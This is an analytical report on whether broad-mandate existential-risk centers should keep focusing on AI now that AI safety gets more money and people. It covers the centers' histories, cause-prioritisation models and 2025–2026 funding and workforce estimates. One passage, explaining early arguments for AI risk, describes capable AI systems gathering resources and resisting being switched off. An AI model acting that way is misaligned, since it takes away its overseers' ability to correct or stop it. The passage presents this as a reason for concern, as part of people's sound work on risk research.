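# Is AI still a neglected risk? The case for and against existential-risk centers' focus on AI since 2023

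## Existential-risk centers and how AI risk became a mainstream concern

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's potential. The wider term, global catastrophic risk, covers death or severe loss on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Most people who study such dangers focus on one, but a few small organizations, here called broad-mandate centers, are meant to study several together.

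In the 2000s and 2010s these centers gave AI a good deal of their attention, partly because few others did. Since 2023 AI companies, governments and large funders have taken up the subject. Should the centers continue to focus on AI, or shift back toward the other dangers in their remit?

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found in a literature review, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, that research on these dangers has grown considerably over two decades. Only "a handful" of centers still have a broad mandate, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). Five of them come up repeatedly in this debate.

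### Five centers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with three years of funding from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, recalls in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that it had a director and three salaried researchers in the early years and about 40 staff at its peak, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. They worked on the ethics of human enhancement, the copying of brains into computers, pandemics, AI, and the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. Some of this breadth was a financial necessity, because the institute had little unrestricted money in its early years and staff sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills.

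The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its founding executive director. The first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015. CSER's *About us* page lists a full-time team of fourteen working on biological, environmental and AI risks and on extreme technological risk in general. In 2025 the center added a master's degree, whose first class had about 30 students from 14 countries. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, told Physics Today that one reason to study risks together is that a volcanic eruption, a changing climate and a nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, so one defense may help against several of them.

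Tallinn also helped to start the Future of Life Institute in 2014, along with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. The institute covers AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, but it is only loosely a research center, since most of its people work on policy, public outreach and grants to other researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* page lists "20+" full-time staff, while Built In's *Future of Life Institute*, a more recent profile on a jobs site, lists 62 employees. By either count, it is probably now the largest of the five.

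The smallest is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank that the risk analysts Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011. Its core team never had more than five people, and was down to one when Barrett left for a government post in late 2024. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum took the blame for this, but also described a "siloed" field with more interest in targeted work on single risks than in work across them. He considered closing the institute but decided against it. GCRI still works on a very wide range of subjects for its size. Baum (2026) lists current projects on AI, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, the effects of militaries on catastrophic risk, and American democracy.

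According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?*, the university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) grew out of a course called "Are We Doomed?". The astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught the course to more than 75 students in spring 2021. A summer research fellowship followed in 2022, and more than 100 students have since taken part. XLab's small permanent staff is funded by grants.

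XLab's short history reflects the wider shift toward AI. Its first large grant, $207,000 from the funder Open Philanthropy, was for student research on existential risks generally. *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (Good Ventures, 2025) records that by May 2025 the same funder was paying for the fellowship through a request for work on "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. The fellowship's subjects narrowed a little later. For summer 2025, the University of Chicago invited projects on AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, climate-driven migration, fragile infrastructure and war between states. The call for 2026, *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, no longer included pathogens or migration, and offered 15 to 20 places for work on AI safety and security, nuclear security, or both together.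 The order of events does not prove that the money drove the choice, and nuclear weapons stayed on the list although the funder's request was about AI. Holz does not rank AI above the other risks. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Holz called biological, climate and nuclear risks major problems too, and rejected the idea that humanity can simply muddle through the nuclear one.

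### Why they took up AI early

FHI turned to AI partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a research project and then the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, and hired two technical researchers in AI safety (technical and policy work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI) in 2011 and 2012.

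The argument that advanced AI could be dangerous rested largely on two ideas. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee decent behavior. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different goals give a system the same reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. If both hold, dangerous behavior could be common in very capable systems unless their designers take care to prevent it, which was a reason to think the problem was large. There was also reason to think it was neglected because, as Sandberg recalls, most mainstream thinkers did not believe AI was advancing very fast, and academic funders like subjects that already have prestige, a track record and a department. AI safety had none of these, but a sheltered institute with a vague remit could still hire people to work on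 it.

In a 2016 statement of their mission, FHI's staff undertook to pursue questions that were critically important, "unduly neglected", and open to at least some useful new insight. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse: it would find an overlooked subject, show that progress was possible, attract bright people, and move on to another subject once the field could stand on its own. Taken literally, this approach is an argument for leaving AI to others once enough people are working on it.

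FHI's own choice of subjects fits the greenhouse less well. It wound down its work on human enhancement around 2010, when academic and public interest was still high, because the likely impact had come to seem minor compared with AI and catastrophic risk. But it expanded its AI work as outside interest grew and *Superintelligence* drew praise from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. Its AI governance program, launched in 2017, became its largest team. That team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, not because its subject had matured, and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. In both cases FHI seems to have followed its estimate of what mattered most, and to have given less weight to how much attention a subject already had than its mission statement suggests.

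Much of this reasoning came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good. It took shape in Oxford around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who was also a senior researcher at FHI. An early paper by Ord showed that some health programs in poor countries did many times more good than others for the same money, so a donor who didn't compare them could lose 99% of the possible benefit. The movement first focused on global poverty, but many of its members later came to think that protecting the long-run future mattered more. They took the idea of existential risk largely from Bostrom. FHI was in turn influenced by the movement, and began to choose topics by asking where its work would make a difference that nobody else would make.

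The movement's main funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and also supported the Future of Life Institute and XLab. Three of the five centers have therefore depended to some degree on one funder's view of where money does the most good, and a change in that view can affect several of them at once.

### From the margins to the mainstream

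AI companies were aware of the subject well before 2023. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's conference in 2011. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute launched a program of AI safety grants and held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter supporting work on safe AI, which thousands of researchers signed. Researchers also moved from the centers to AI companies. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a journalist's account by Ough, follows the researcher Jan Leike from FHI to OpenAI and then Anthropic. Leike helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. But until the end of 2022, all this happened mostly out of public view.

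OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within weeks tens of millions of people had used it. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Developers did not pause, but the letter put the subject on front pages. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks coordinated the statement, and the comparison was deliberate, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki profile *Dan Hendrycks*. Centers with broad mandates were already studying both of the other dangers.

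Governments took up AI risk that autumn. On November 1 and 2, 2023, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute at about the same time, and several other countries later founded their own. In 2025, however, the British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though both kept testing advanced models.

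Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also organized, founding the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In the forum's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Meserole credits the group with helping to pioneer "frontier AI frameworks", documents in which a company explains how it will manage the most severe risks from its most advanced models.

Holz told Shapira in early 2026 that some heads of AI companies have said they would welcome regulation as long as it applied worldwide, and that many will admit the risks in private. By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were arguing in public about how fast to develop AI, and some proposed to pace development.

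The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an offshoot of FHI, was founded on the premise that AI was likely to transform the world within decades. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes that premise as speculative ten years earlier. GovAI's staff now take the transformation for granted and ask what decision-makers can do about it. Still, all of these events are evidence only of attention. Holding a summit or signing a statement requires little commitment, and a company that says it takes a risk seriously may spend very little on reducing it.

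### How FHI closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on April 16, 2024, and its closing statement is the closest the field has come to declaring victory. Staff wrote that topics which had "once struggled to eke out a precarious existence at the margins" of one philosophy department were now being worked on at leading AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits and specialized research centers. The closure could be read as a sign that the institute had finished its job of nurturing these topics until others took them up.

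FHI's own statement contradicts that reading, attributing the closure to "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, lead researchers and junior staff gradually left, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation". FHI did not lack money. It never spent a large part of the £13.3 million it had won in 2018, because the faculty restricted hiring.

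Others put some of the blame on FHI itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, with an apology. The university suspended and investigated him, and in August concluded that he did not hold racist views. According to Bostrom, the university denied that the email had anything to do with the closure and said only that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI. Ough found that Oxford had not contradicted this, and the university's public statement refers to a routine review of its research structures. Nobody on either side has said that FHI closed because its work was done. Before it closed, its senior staff looked for ways to save it, including a transfer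 to the physics faculty.

So FHI's closure is poor evidence that broad-mandate centers are no longer useful, or that they should drop AI. But the observation in its closing statement could still be true, regardless of why the institute closed.

### The argument for turning back

The case for moving these centers' effort from AI to other risks uses the effective altruists' way of comparing problems. Neglectedness is how few resources go to a problem, and importance is how much good would come of solving the whole of it. Marginal value is the good done by one more dollar or one more person, given what others already do. The argument then has four premises, and it needs all of them:

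1. Neglectedness predicts marginal value. Other things being equal, one more researcher does more good on a problem that few people work on.
2. AI risk is no longer neglected.
3. Other existential and global catastrophic risks are neglected enough to outweigh AI's greater importance. Without this, AI could be crowded and still be the best thing to work on.
4. Broad-mandate centers are well placed to work on those other risks. A gap in biosecurity or nuclear policy is no reason for a particular center to change course if its staff could do little to fill it.

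## What neglectedness means and when it predicts the value of more work

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "neglected" means, and people in this debate use the word in at least four ways.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Neglectedness* uses the simplest definition, that a problem is neglected if few resources go to it in absolute terms. A problem can also be neglected relative to its importance, if it receives few resources for the amount of harm it does. In a third sense, a problem is neglected if it receives less than it deserves, and judging that requires a view about the right amount. Finally, a problem can count as neglected if other funders undervalue it, because they care less about the people it affects or know less about it.

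Tuberculosis is neglected in some of these senses and not in others. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy compares causes in global health, and reproduces rough figures for yearly deaths and for yearly spending by philanthropists and aid agencies. Dividing the spending by the deaths gives the last column here:

| Cause of death | Deaths a year | Spending a year | Spending per death |
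|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.9 million | about $10 billion | about $11,000 |
| Malaria | 0.6 million | about $2.5 billion | about $4,200 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.2 million | about $2 billion | about $1,700 |
| Lead exposure | 0.9 million | $10–15 million | $11–17 |

Tuberculosis is not neglected in absolute terms, since it gets more than a hundred times as much money as lead exposure. Relative to the deaths it causes, it looks neglected compared with HIV but very well funded compared with lead. The table doesn't show whether tuberculosis gets too little money, because that depends on what another million dollars would buy. If cheap treatments are still going unfunded, $2 billion is too little. Oehlsen suggests that lead, malaria and tuberculosis attract less money than cancer partly because their victims live mostly in poorer countries. A donor who values all lives equally may therefore find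 good opportunities that others have passed over.

The argument for turning back relies on the first sense: AI risk used to have very little funding and very few people working on it, and now it has more of both. Its opponents often reply in the third sense, that AI risk still gets far less than it should, and both claims can be true.

### The formula

Around 2013, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed an informal way of comparing problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the forum's entry *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI, one of the five centers, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. People now use the framework to judge the centers' own work.

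The best-known statement of it is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organization that advises people on careers that do good. It splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

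Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is marginal value.

To see how the factors combine, suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, so each percent solved is worth 10. The world spends $100 million a year on the problem, and a 1% increase in resources solves another 0.05% of it. An extra $1 million is then a 1% increase and does 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5 units of good. If the world spent $1 billion instead, the same $1 million would be only a 0.1% increase and would do 0.05 units of good.

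80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem that gets $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that gets $1 billion scores 4. The organization is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the total scores differ by at least four points, and it treats smaller gaps as close calls. A tenfold rise in spending on AI risk would therefore lower its score by two points, which is not enough to reverse any ranking that 80,000 Hours was confident about, though a hundredfold rise would erase a four-point lead.

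### From an identity to a prediction

The formula is true by definition, however returns change as a field grows, so it predicts nothing on its own, as Moorhouse (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*. In the invented example, the extra $1 million did a tenth as much good in the richer field only because tractability stayed at 0.05. If tractability had been ten times higher there, the money would have done equal good in either field.

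Predictions need a further assumption, and the usual one is that importance and tractability stay the same however much people spend. Call total resources R, and call importance multiplied by tractability k. A small addition to resources, dR, is a fraction dR/R of what is already there, so it adds k·dR/R of good. Adding up all these small gains gives a logarithm:

> total good done = k·log(R), plus a constant
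>
> value of one more dollar = k/R

Under this assumption, going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. A tenfold rise in resources cuts the value of the next dollar to a tenth, which is the standard form of premise 1.

Returns could also diminish faster or more slowly than that. The more general version is:

> value of one more dollar = k/R^η

Here η (the Greek letter eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. A tenfold rise in resources divides marginal value by 10^η, so the choice of η makes a great deal of difference:

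| η | Kind of returns | Marginal value after a tenfold rise | After a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | 100% | 100% |
| 0.375 | slowly diminishing | 42% | 18% |
| 1 | logarithmic | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | quickly diminishing | 3% | 0.1% |

The value of η reflects how the available projects vary in quality. Suppose funders pay for the best projects first and lower their standards as the money grows. If many projects are almost as good as the best ones, standards fall slowly and η is small, whereas η is large if the best projects are far ahead of the rest. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* (2024) works this out exactly for project quality that follows a power law, a distribution with a few outstanding projects and a long tail of poor ones. η is 1 if halving the standard doubles the amount that funders could spend, and 0.375 if halving it multiplies that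 amount by a little over six.

According to the same post, Open Philanthropy used that last figure, an η of 0.375, to model GiveWell's returns in 2021, and has since said that it thinks of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Neither is a measurement of returns to research on catastrophic risk. GiveWell's grants pay for things like mosquito nets, which can absorb a lot of money at nearly the same quality, and there's no particular reason to expect the same of research. Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the post, still leaned toward the logarithmic model for finding important breakthroughs, but was less sure about funding research, because a funder who advertises can probably find any amount of mediocre research to pay for.

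So premise 1 has the direction right for any η above zero, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. After a tenfold rise in resources for AI risk, an extra dollar might do a tenth as much good as before, or more than two-fifths as much. Both figures assume diminishing returns.

### Returns that rise first

On a very new problem, the second dollar may do more good than the first. The first people to work on it have to build up the knowledge from scratch. They usually have to found an organization in which everyone is a beginner, and then persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. Saulius Šimčikas (2020) makes this argument in *A cause can be too neglected*, after looking into the welfare of baitfish, fish bred for stocking lakes, and rodents fed to pet snakes. Hardly anyone seemed to be working on these, which Šimčikas at first counted as an advantage. The discussion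 below the post includes a similar point from Ben Todd about small charities, where the fifth member of staff can easily add more than the fourth because a bigger team can specialize and share its fixed costs.

William MacAskill, also quoted there, thinks that returns follow an S-curve, rising at first and diminishing later. His example was AI. If nobody had ever studied it and people suddenly realized how important it was, they would have no idea what to do. He thought that war between great powers might matter just as much, but that effective altruists had already done the early work on AI, which was a reason to continue. This is a direct argument against moving away from AI, although it dates from 2020, when the field was much smaller.

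Feng goes further and argues that most real problems follow an S-curve. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. More investment lowers costs and pays for the storage and grid connections that make earlier investment more useful, so Feng thinks a donor who avoids solar as "crowded" could be making a mistake. The figures show that much work remains, but not that the latest dollar did more good than the one before it. Governments and private investors would probably have spent much of this money anyway.

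The standard reply is that the tractability score already accounts for this. If the first few researchers achieve little, a 1% increase in resources solves very little of the problem, and the score should be low. Šimčikas accepted that the formula remains true, but said that people who use it casually don't make this adjustment. The formula also can't be applied to a problem that nobody works on, because any spending at all is an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might rise at very small scales, but expects this more within single organizations than across whole problems. It adds that early work also shows whether the problem is worth pursuing.

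The work needed to start research on a new subject is a good reason for a center not to spread its staff across half a dozen subjects that nobody has studied. It is a weaker reason not to return to research on nuclear war or pandemics, because people have studied those subjects for decades and some of the centers never stopped working on them.

### Problems that pay off only when finished

Solving some problems is worth almost nothing until the work is complete. Arepo (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, calls these "clustered value problems" and gives as examples eliminating an infectious disease, developing a vaccine, and making advanced AI safe, if even a small mistake in its design could be disastrous. Suppose such a problem takes a fixed number of hours to solve. People may well do the easy parts first, but someone has to do the hard parts too, so the result depends equally on every hour.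 Diminishing returns and neglectedness would then be irrelevant.

The trouble is that nobody knows the number of hours. Moorhouse considers a problem that is worth solving but has no value at all when partly solved, and whose difficulty is uncertain over a very wide range. Say that it will cost somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion, and that the true figure is as likely to lie between $100 million and $1 billion as between $1 billion and $10 billion, or between $10 billion and $100 billion. Raising total spending from $1 billion to $2 billion then increases the chance of success by about 10 percentage points. So does raising it from $10 billion to $20 billion, at ten times the cost. In general, if the difficulty lies between x and y and the world has already spent E, then:

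> added chance of success per extra dollar = 1 ÷ (E × log(y/x))

With x and y fixed, this is inversely proportional to E, as in the logarithmic model. A problem with no partial credit can therefore have diminishing expected returns, because with each extra dollar spent, it becomes more likely that someone has already solved the problem or that the solution is still far off. The formula also implies that when uncertainty is wider, any one contributor should expect to make less difference.

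This depends on the difficulty being spread evenly across the range in this way, an assumption Moorhouse makes for convenience and does not believe is exactly true. In a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt gave a case where it fails badly. If one part of a task is of unknown difficulty and another will certainly take 1,000 units of effort, the first 1,000 units can't finish the task, but the total needed may well be only slightly higher. For example, increasing spending on vaccinating the whole world from $1 million to $2 million gets nobody closer to success, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might be enough.

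Arepo's objection works when people know roughly how much remains to be done, so it doesn't work well for AI safety, where controlling very advanced systems could turn out to be easy or extraordinarily hard.

### Why the money went where it did

A more serious difficulty for premise 1 is that other funders don't spend at random. If all donors had the same values and information and tried to do as much good as possible, they would move money from worse problems to better ones until the last dollar did the same amount of good on every problem they funded. Among those problems, neglectedness would then not predict the value of more work. Receiving no money at all would be a bad sign, because donors would have left those problems out for being poor value.

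Real donors are nothing like that, but some try to be. Oehlsen writes that Open Philanthropy compares opportunities across its global health work and moves money toward the better ones until marginal returns are equal. To the extent that this succeeds, an extra dollar does no more good in that portfolio's small programs than in its large ones. 80,000 Hours accepts the general point and says that neglectedness is a good guide only when other people neglect the problem for bad reasons.

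It does name one such bad reason, that society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations. Someone who cares about a group ten times as much as the average person does can expect about ten times as much impact from working on its behalf. But this doesn't help choose between AI and the centers' other subjects, because future generations have a stake in avoiding every existential risk.

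Comparisons over time have the same difficulty. Premise 1 holds other things equal, but as Arepo remarks, other things are always changing in a large field. In the model, the value of the next dollar is k/R. If funders put more into AI risk after 2022 because it was fashionable, then R rose while k stayed the same, and marginal value fell by as much as the formula predicts. But if they did so because ChatGPT and its successors were good evidence that the danger was larger than they had thought, or because researchers now had capable systems to experiment on, then k rose too, and marginal value would have fallen by less or could even have risen. We can't tell which happened from the amount of money alone.

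### Neglectedness or a direct look

Some critics within effective altruism would stop treating neglectedness as a separate factor. They define tractability as the share of a problem that one more dollar solves, whereas 80,000 Hours uses the share that a 1% increase in resources solves. Under the critics' definition, importance multiplied by tractability gives marginal value directly. The number of people already working on a problem still affects its tractability, but so do political opposition, commercial incentives and how much coordination a solution requires. On a graph of good done against resources spent, importance is the height the curve eventually reaches, and neglectedness is the current position along the horizontal axis. Someone who knows that position still needs to know the curve's shape to tell how steep it is there.

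In practice, however, nobody knows the shape of the curve. It is very hard to say how much good an extra $1,000 would do in AI safety. It is somewhat easier to guess how much of the problem twice as many researchers would solve, and then to count the researchers. Oehlsen defends the three criteria on these grounds, as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. But Oehlsen also finds tractability the hardest to judge, with many causes ending up in a vague middle range. When every problem looks about equally tractable, importance and neglectedness decide the ranking. Only neglectedness is easy to count, so it may well get more weight than it deserves.

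There is some evidence that people dismiss causes because they don't seem neglected. Arepo noted that 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change listed the US government's spending of roughly $8 billion a year as an argument against working on the problem. He also reported several conversations in which people dismissed climate change just because it was "not very neglected". *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) describes the same habit of treating a cause's high profile as a sign that more work on it would be wasted. 80,000 Hours replied to Arepo that its framework also includes personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference between problems for a particular person.

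A related proposal is to assess individual projects instead of relying on the neglectedness heuristic. Much of the money in a crowded field goes to weak projects, so good ones can remain unfunded. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy still found room to support work on designing proteins by computer that won a Nobel Prize. A funder who considered only whether science was neglected would have missed that opportunity.

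Defenders of the heuristic answer that examples like this one support it, because they are neglected parts of crowded fields. That's fair, but it makes the heuristic easy to manipulate, because every neglected field is part of a larger one that isn't neglected. At the extreme, a single poor person whom no charity has reached is a completely neglected problem, though helping that person does no more good per dollar than helping the neighbors. 80,000 Hours concedes that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. "AI risk" is a very broad category, so it may be crowded as a whole but still include questions that hardly anyone studies.

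Evaluating a project directly still requires some idea of how many other people work in the field and what they plan to do next, because these partly determine whether someone else would have done the project anyway, and therefore how valuable it is. For a single grant or paper, a close look at the work should probably override any general rule about crowded fields. The rule is more useful to a center choosing its main subject for the next ten years, because the center can't inspect projects that don't exist yet.

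### How much would be enough?

In 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked what it would look like for AI safety to no longer be neglected. Several well-informed people had apparently begun to say that the field was at or near that point. Others disagreed, and there was no accepted test for whether a field is neglected.

The most demanding standard was the scale of the global effort against climate change or of American defense. Governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such problems. Tens of thousands of people may work on strategy and legislation alone, and many more contribute simply because it is their job. There are backup plans, such as geoengineering for climate change, and it seems at least plausible that the world is on course to cope. AI safety fell far short of that standard and still does, whatever the exact amounts spent on it.

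The same person suggested that those who called the field "non-neglected" might mean only that it was no longer so neglected that working on it was automatically the best choice for everyone, even people with a big advantage in another area. Another participant gave 15,000 full-time scientists as an example of a threshold, without endorsing the number. Others wanted to see whether media attention would lead to action, with far more than a few hundred people working on the problem and governments giving it priority even when it conflicted with their other goals. Someone else proposed waiting to call the field non-neglected until good solutions were on track to arrive in time. A sensible objection was that neglectedness should refer to the resources going into a problem, not the chance of solving it, since a problem can absorb enormous resources and remain unsolved.

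After effective altruism's 2024 conference in London, one attendee wrote that AI safety was clearly no longer neglected within the movement, and possibly not outside it either. Someone replied that the level of interest at the conference wasn't enough to show this. If AI safety ought to get as much attention as climate change, they argued, it would still be neglected even if the whole conference were about AI. The attendee agreed that one small movement's attention was the wrong measure and withdrew the claim.

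The reply is correct, and it applies equally to people who say that AI safety is still neglected. The size of a field doesn't show whether it is neglected without some view of how large it should be. The logarithmic model at least defines that proper size. In this model, a fixed total of resources does the most good when k/R is the same for every problem, so each problem should receive resources in proportion to its k. A problem that is five times as important as another and equally tractable should get five times as much.

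By this standard, a problem can be badly underfunded and still not be the best place for the next dollar. Suppose AI safety receives a tenth of its proper share and some other risk receives a hundredth. Both need more, but an extra dollar does ten times as much good on the other risk. The comparison with climate and defense is therefore a good answer to the claim that the world now does enough about AI, but it doesn't answer the argument for turning back to other risks. That argument requires only that another risk be further behind, even if AI safety is far too small.

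## How much work on AI risk there is now, and how much of it replaces a center's

Rough figures for money and people make it possible to test the second premise, that AI risk is no longer neglected. A center deciding how to use its staff also needs to know about substitution, meaning how far other organizations' work makes its own unnecessary, because a field can grow tenfold without anyone else doing what that center does.

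### Philanthropic money

As of August 2026, the main philanthropic funders of AI safety had given, or looked likely to give, roughly these amounts:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
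| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Four smaller funds | about $20 million | $10–25 million |
| Total | about $0.55 billion | about $1.8 billion |

Most of these figures are best guesses from grant databases, job advertisements and announcements. Longview's figure is the money it directs as an adviser to rich donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, who helped start two of the five centers. A little of the money appears in two rows, but this barely changes the totals. For example, Coefficient Giving supports one of the smaller funds, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, has joined Tallinn in paying for Lightcone Commons.

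The guesswork in the 2026 column is a bigger problem. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and doubling the difference gives the $350 million. That method is shaky because Longview's total could depend on a few very large gifts. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from the "AI Resilience" program it announced in June. According to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, in Transformer, a newsletter funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, the program will give over $130 million to work on pandemics, cybersecurity, safer models and AI's effects on young people. Much of that work falls outside AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would equal its total giving to all causes in 2025.

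If Longview directs nothing more in the second half of the year and only a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's money goes to AI safety, the 2026 total falls to about $1.4 billion, still two and a half times the 2025 total. The 2025 total is itself somewhat too low, because Coefficient Giving's figure for that year counts only the grants it has made public.

The estimate depends even more on how AI safety is defined. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models the future funding of "strict" AI safety and starts from $0.22 billion in 2025, two-fifths of the total in the table.

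Several people in the field, including an employee of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), roughly estimated that spending on AI safety in 2022 totaled $300 million. That includes about $50 million that AI companies spent on their own safety teams and about $100 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. However, a later tally of the Future Fund's grants found only about $32 million for AI safety. Philanthropic funding in 2022 was probably between $150 million and $220 million.

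Philanthropic funding grew roughly 2.5- to 3.6-fold between 2022 and 2025, and will have grown eight- to twelvefold by the end of 2026 if the expected figures in the table prove correct. Toby Ord estimated that all spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold rise since 2022 would by itself have cut the value of an extra dollar to about a tenth of its 2022 value.

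### People

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. In 2022 there were about 400 full-time equivalents, 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in those other areas. The technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

These counts cover organizations known for AI safety, so they miss many Chinese groups and academics who do the same work under another label. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the count gave the center 10 technical staff when it had about 18. The count lists 50 technical staff at the British government's AI Security Institute, but the institute puts the number at more than 100. Other figures are too high. The count put 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence,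 where a member of staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the governance of transformative AI. On balance, the true total is probably higher than 1,100.

The same count includes only thirteen people at broad-mandate centers, just over 1% of the field. Three are at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and ten are at the Future of Life Institute. The count omits GCRI and XLab. Even if it misses half of the centers' AI staff, the field would hardly shrink if all of them stopped working on AI, though it could lose work that nobody else does.

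Funding is also growing faster than the workforce. In 2025 there was about half a million dollars of philanthropic funding for each person in the field. If the workforce has kept growing by about a fifth a year and the 2026 grants arrive as expected, there will be nearly $1.4 million per person in 2026. These ratios are crude, because philanthropy doesn't pay for the staff of companies and governments, and some of it buys computing power. But they suggest that funding has become much less scarce than people who can use it, and a center contributes mainly people.

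### Government institutes

Britain's AISI is the larger of the two best-known government institutes. The science ministry, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over those four years, this would raise the institute's budget to £90 million a year. The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity, most of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, but this spending belongs with work on pandemics.

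The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Congress provides $10 million of this, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received a total of $55 million for AI research, according to the congressional letter *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, and $26 million for a minimal version.

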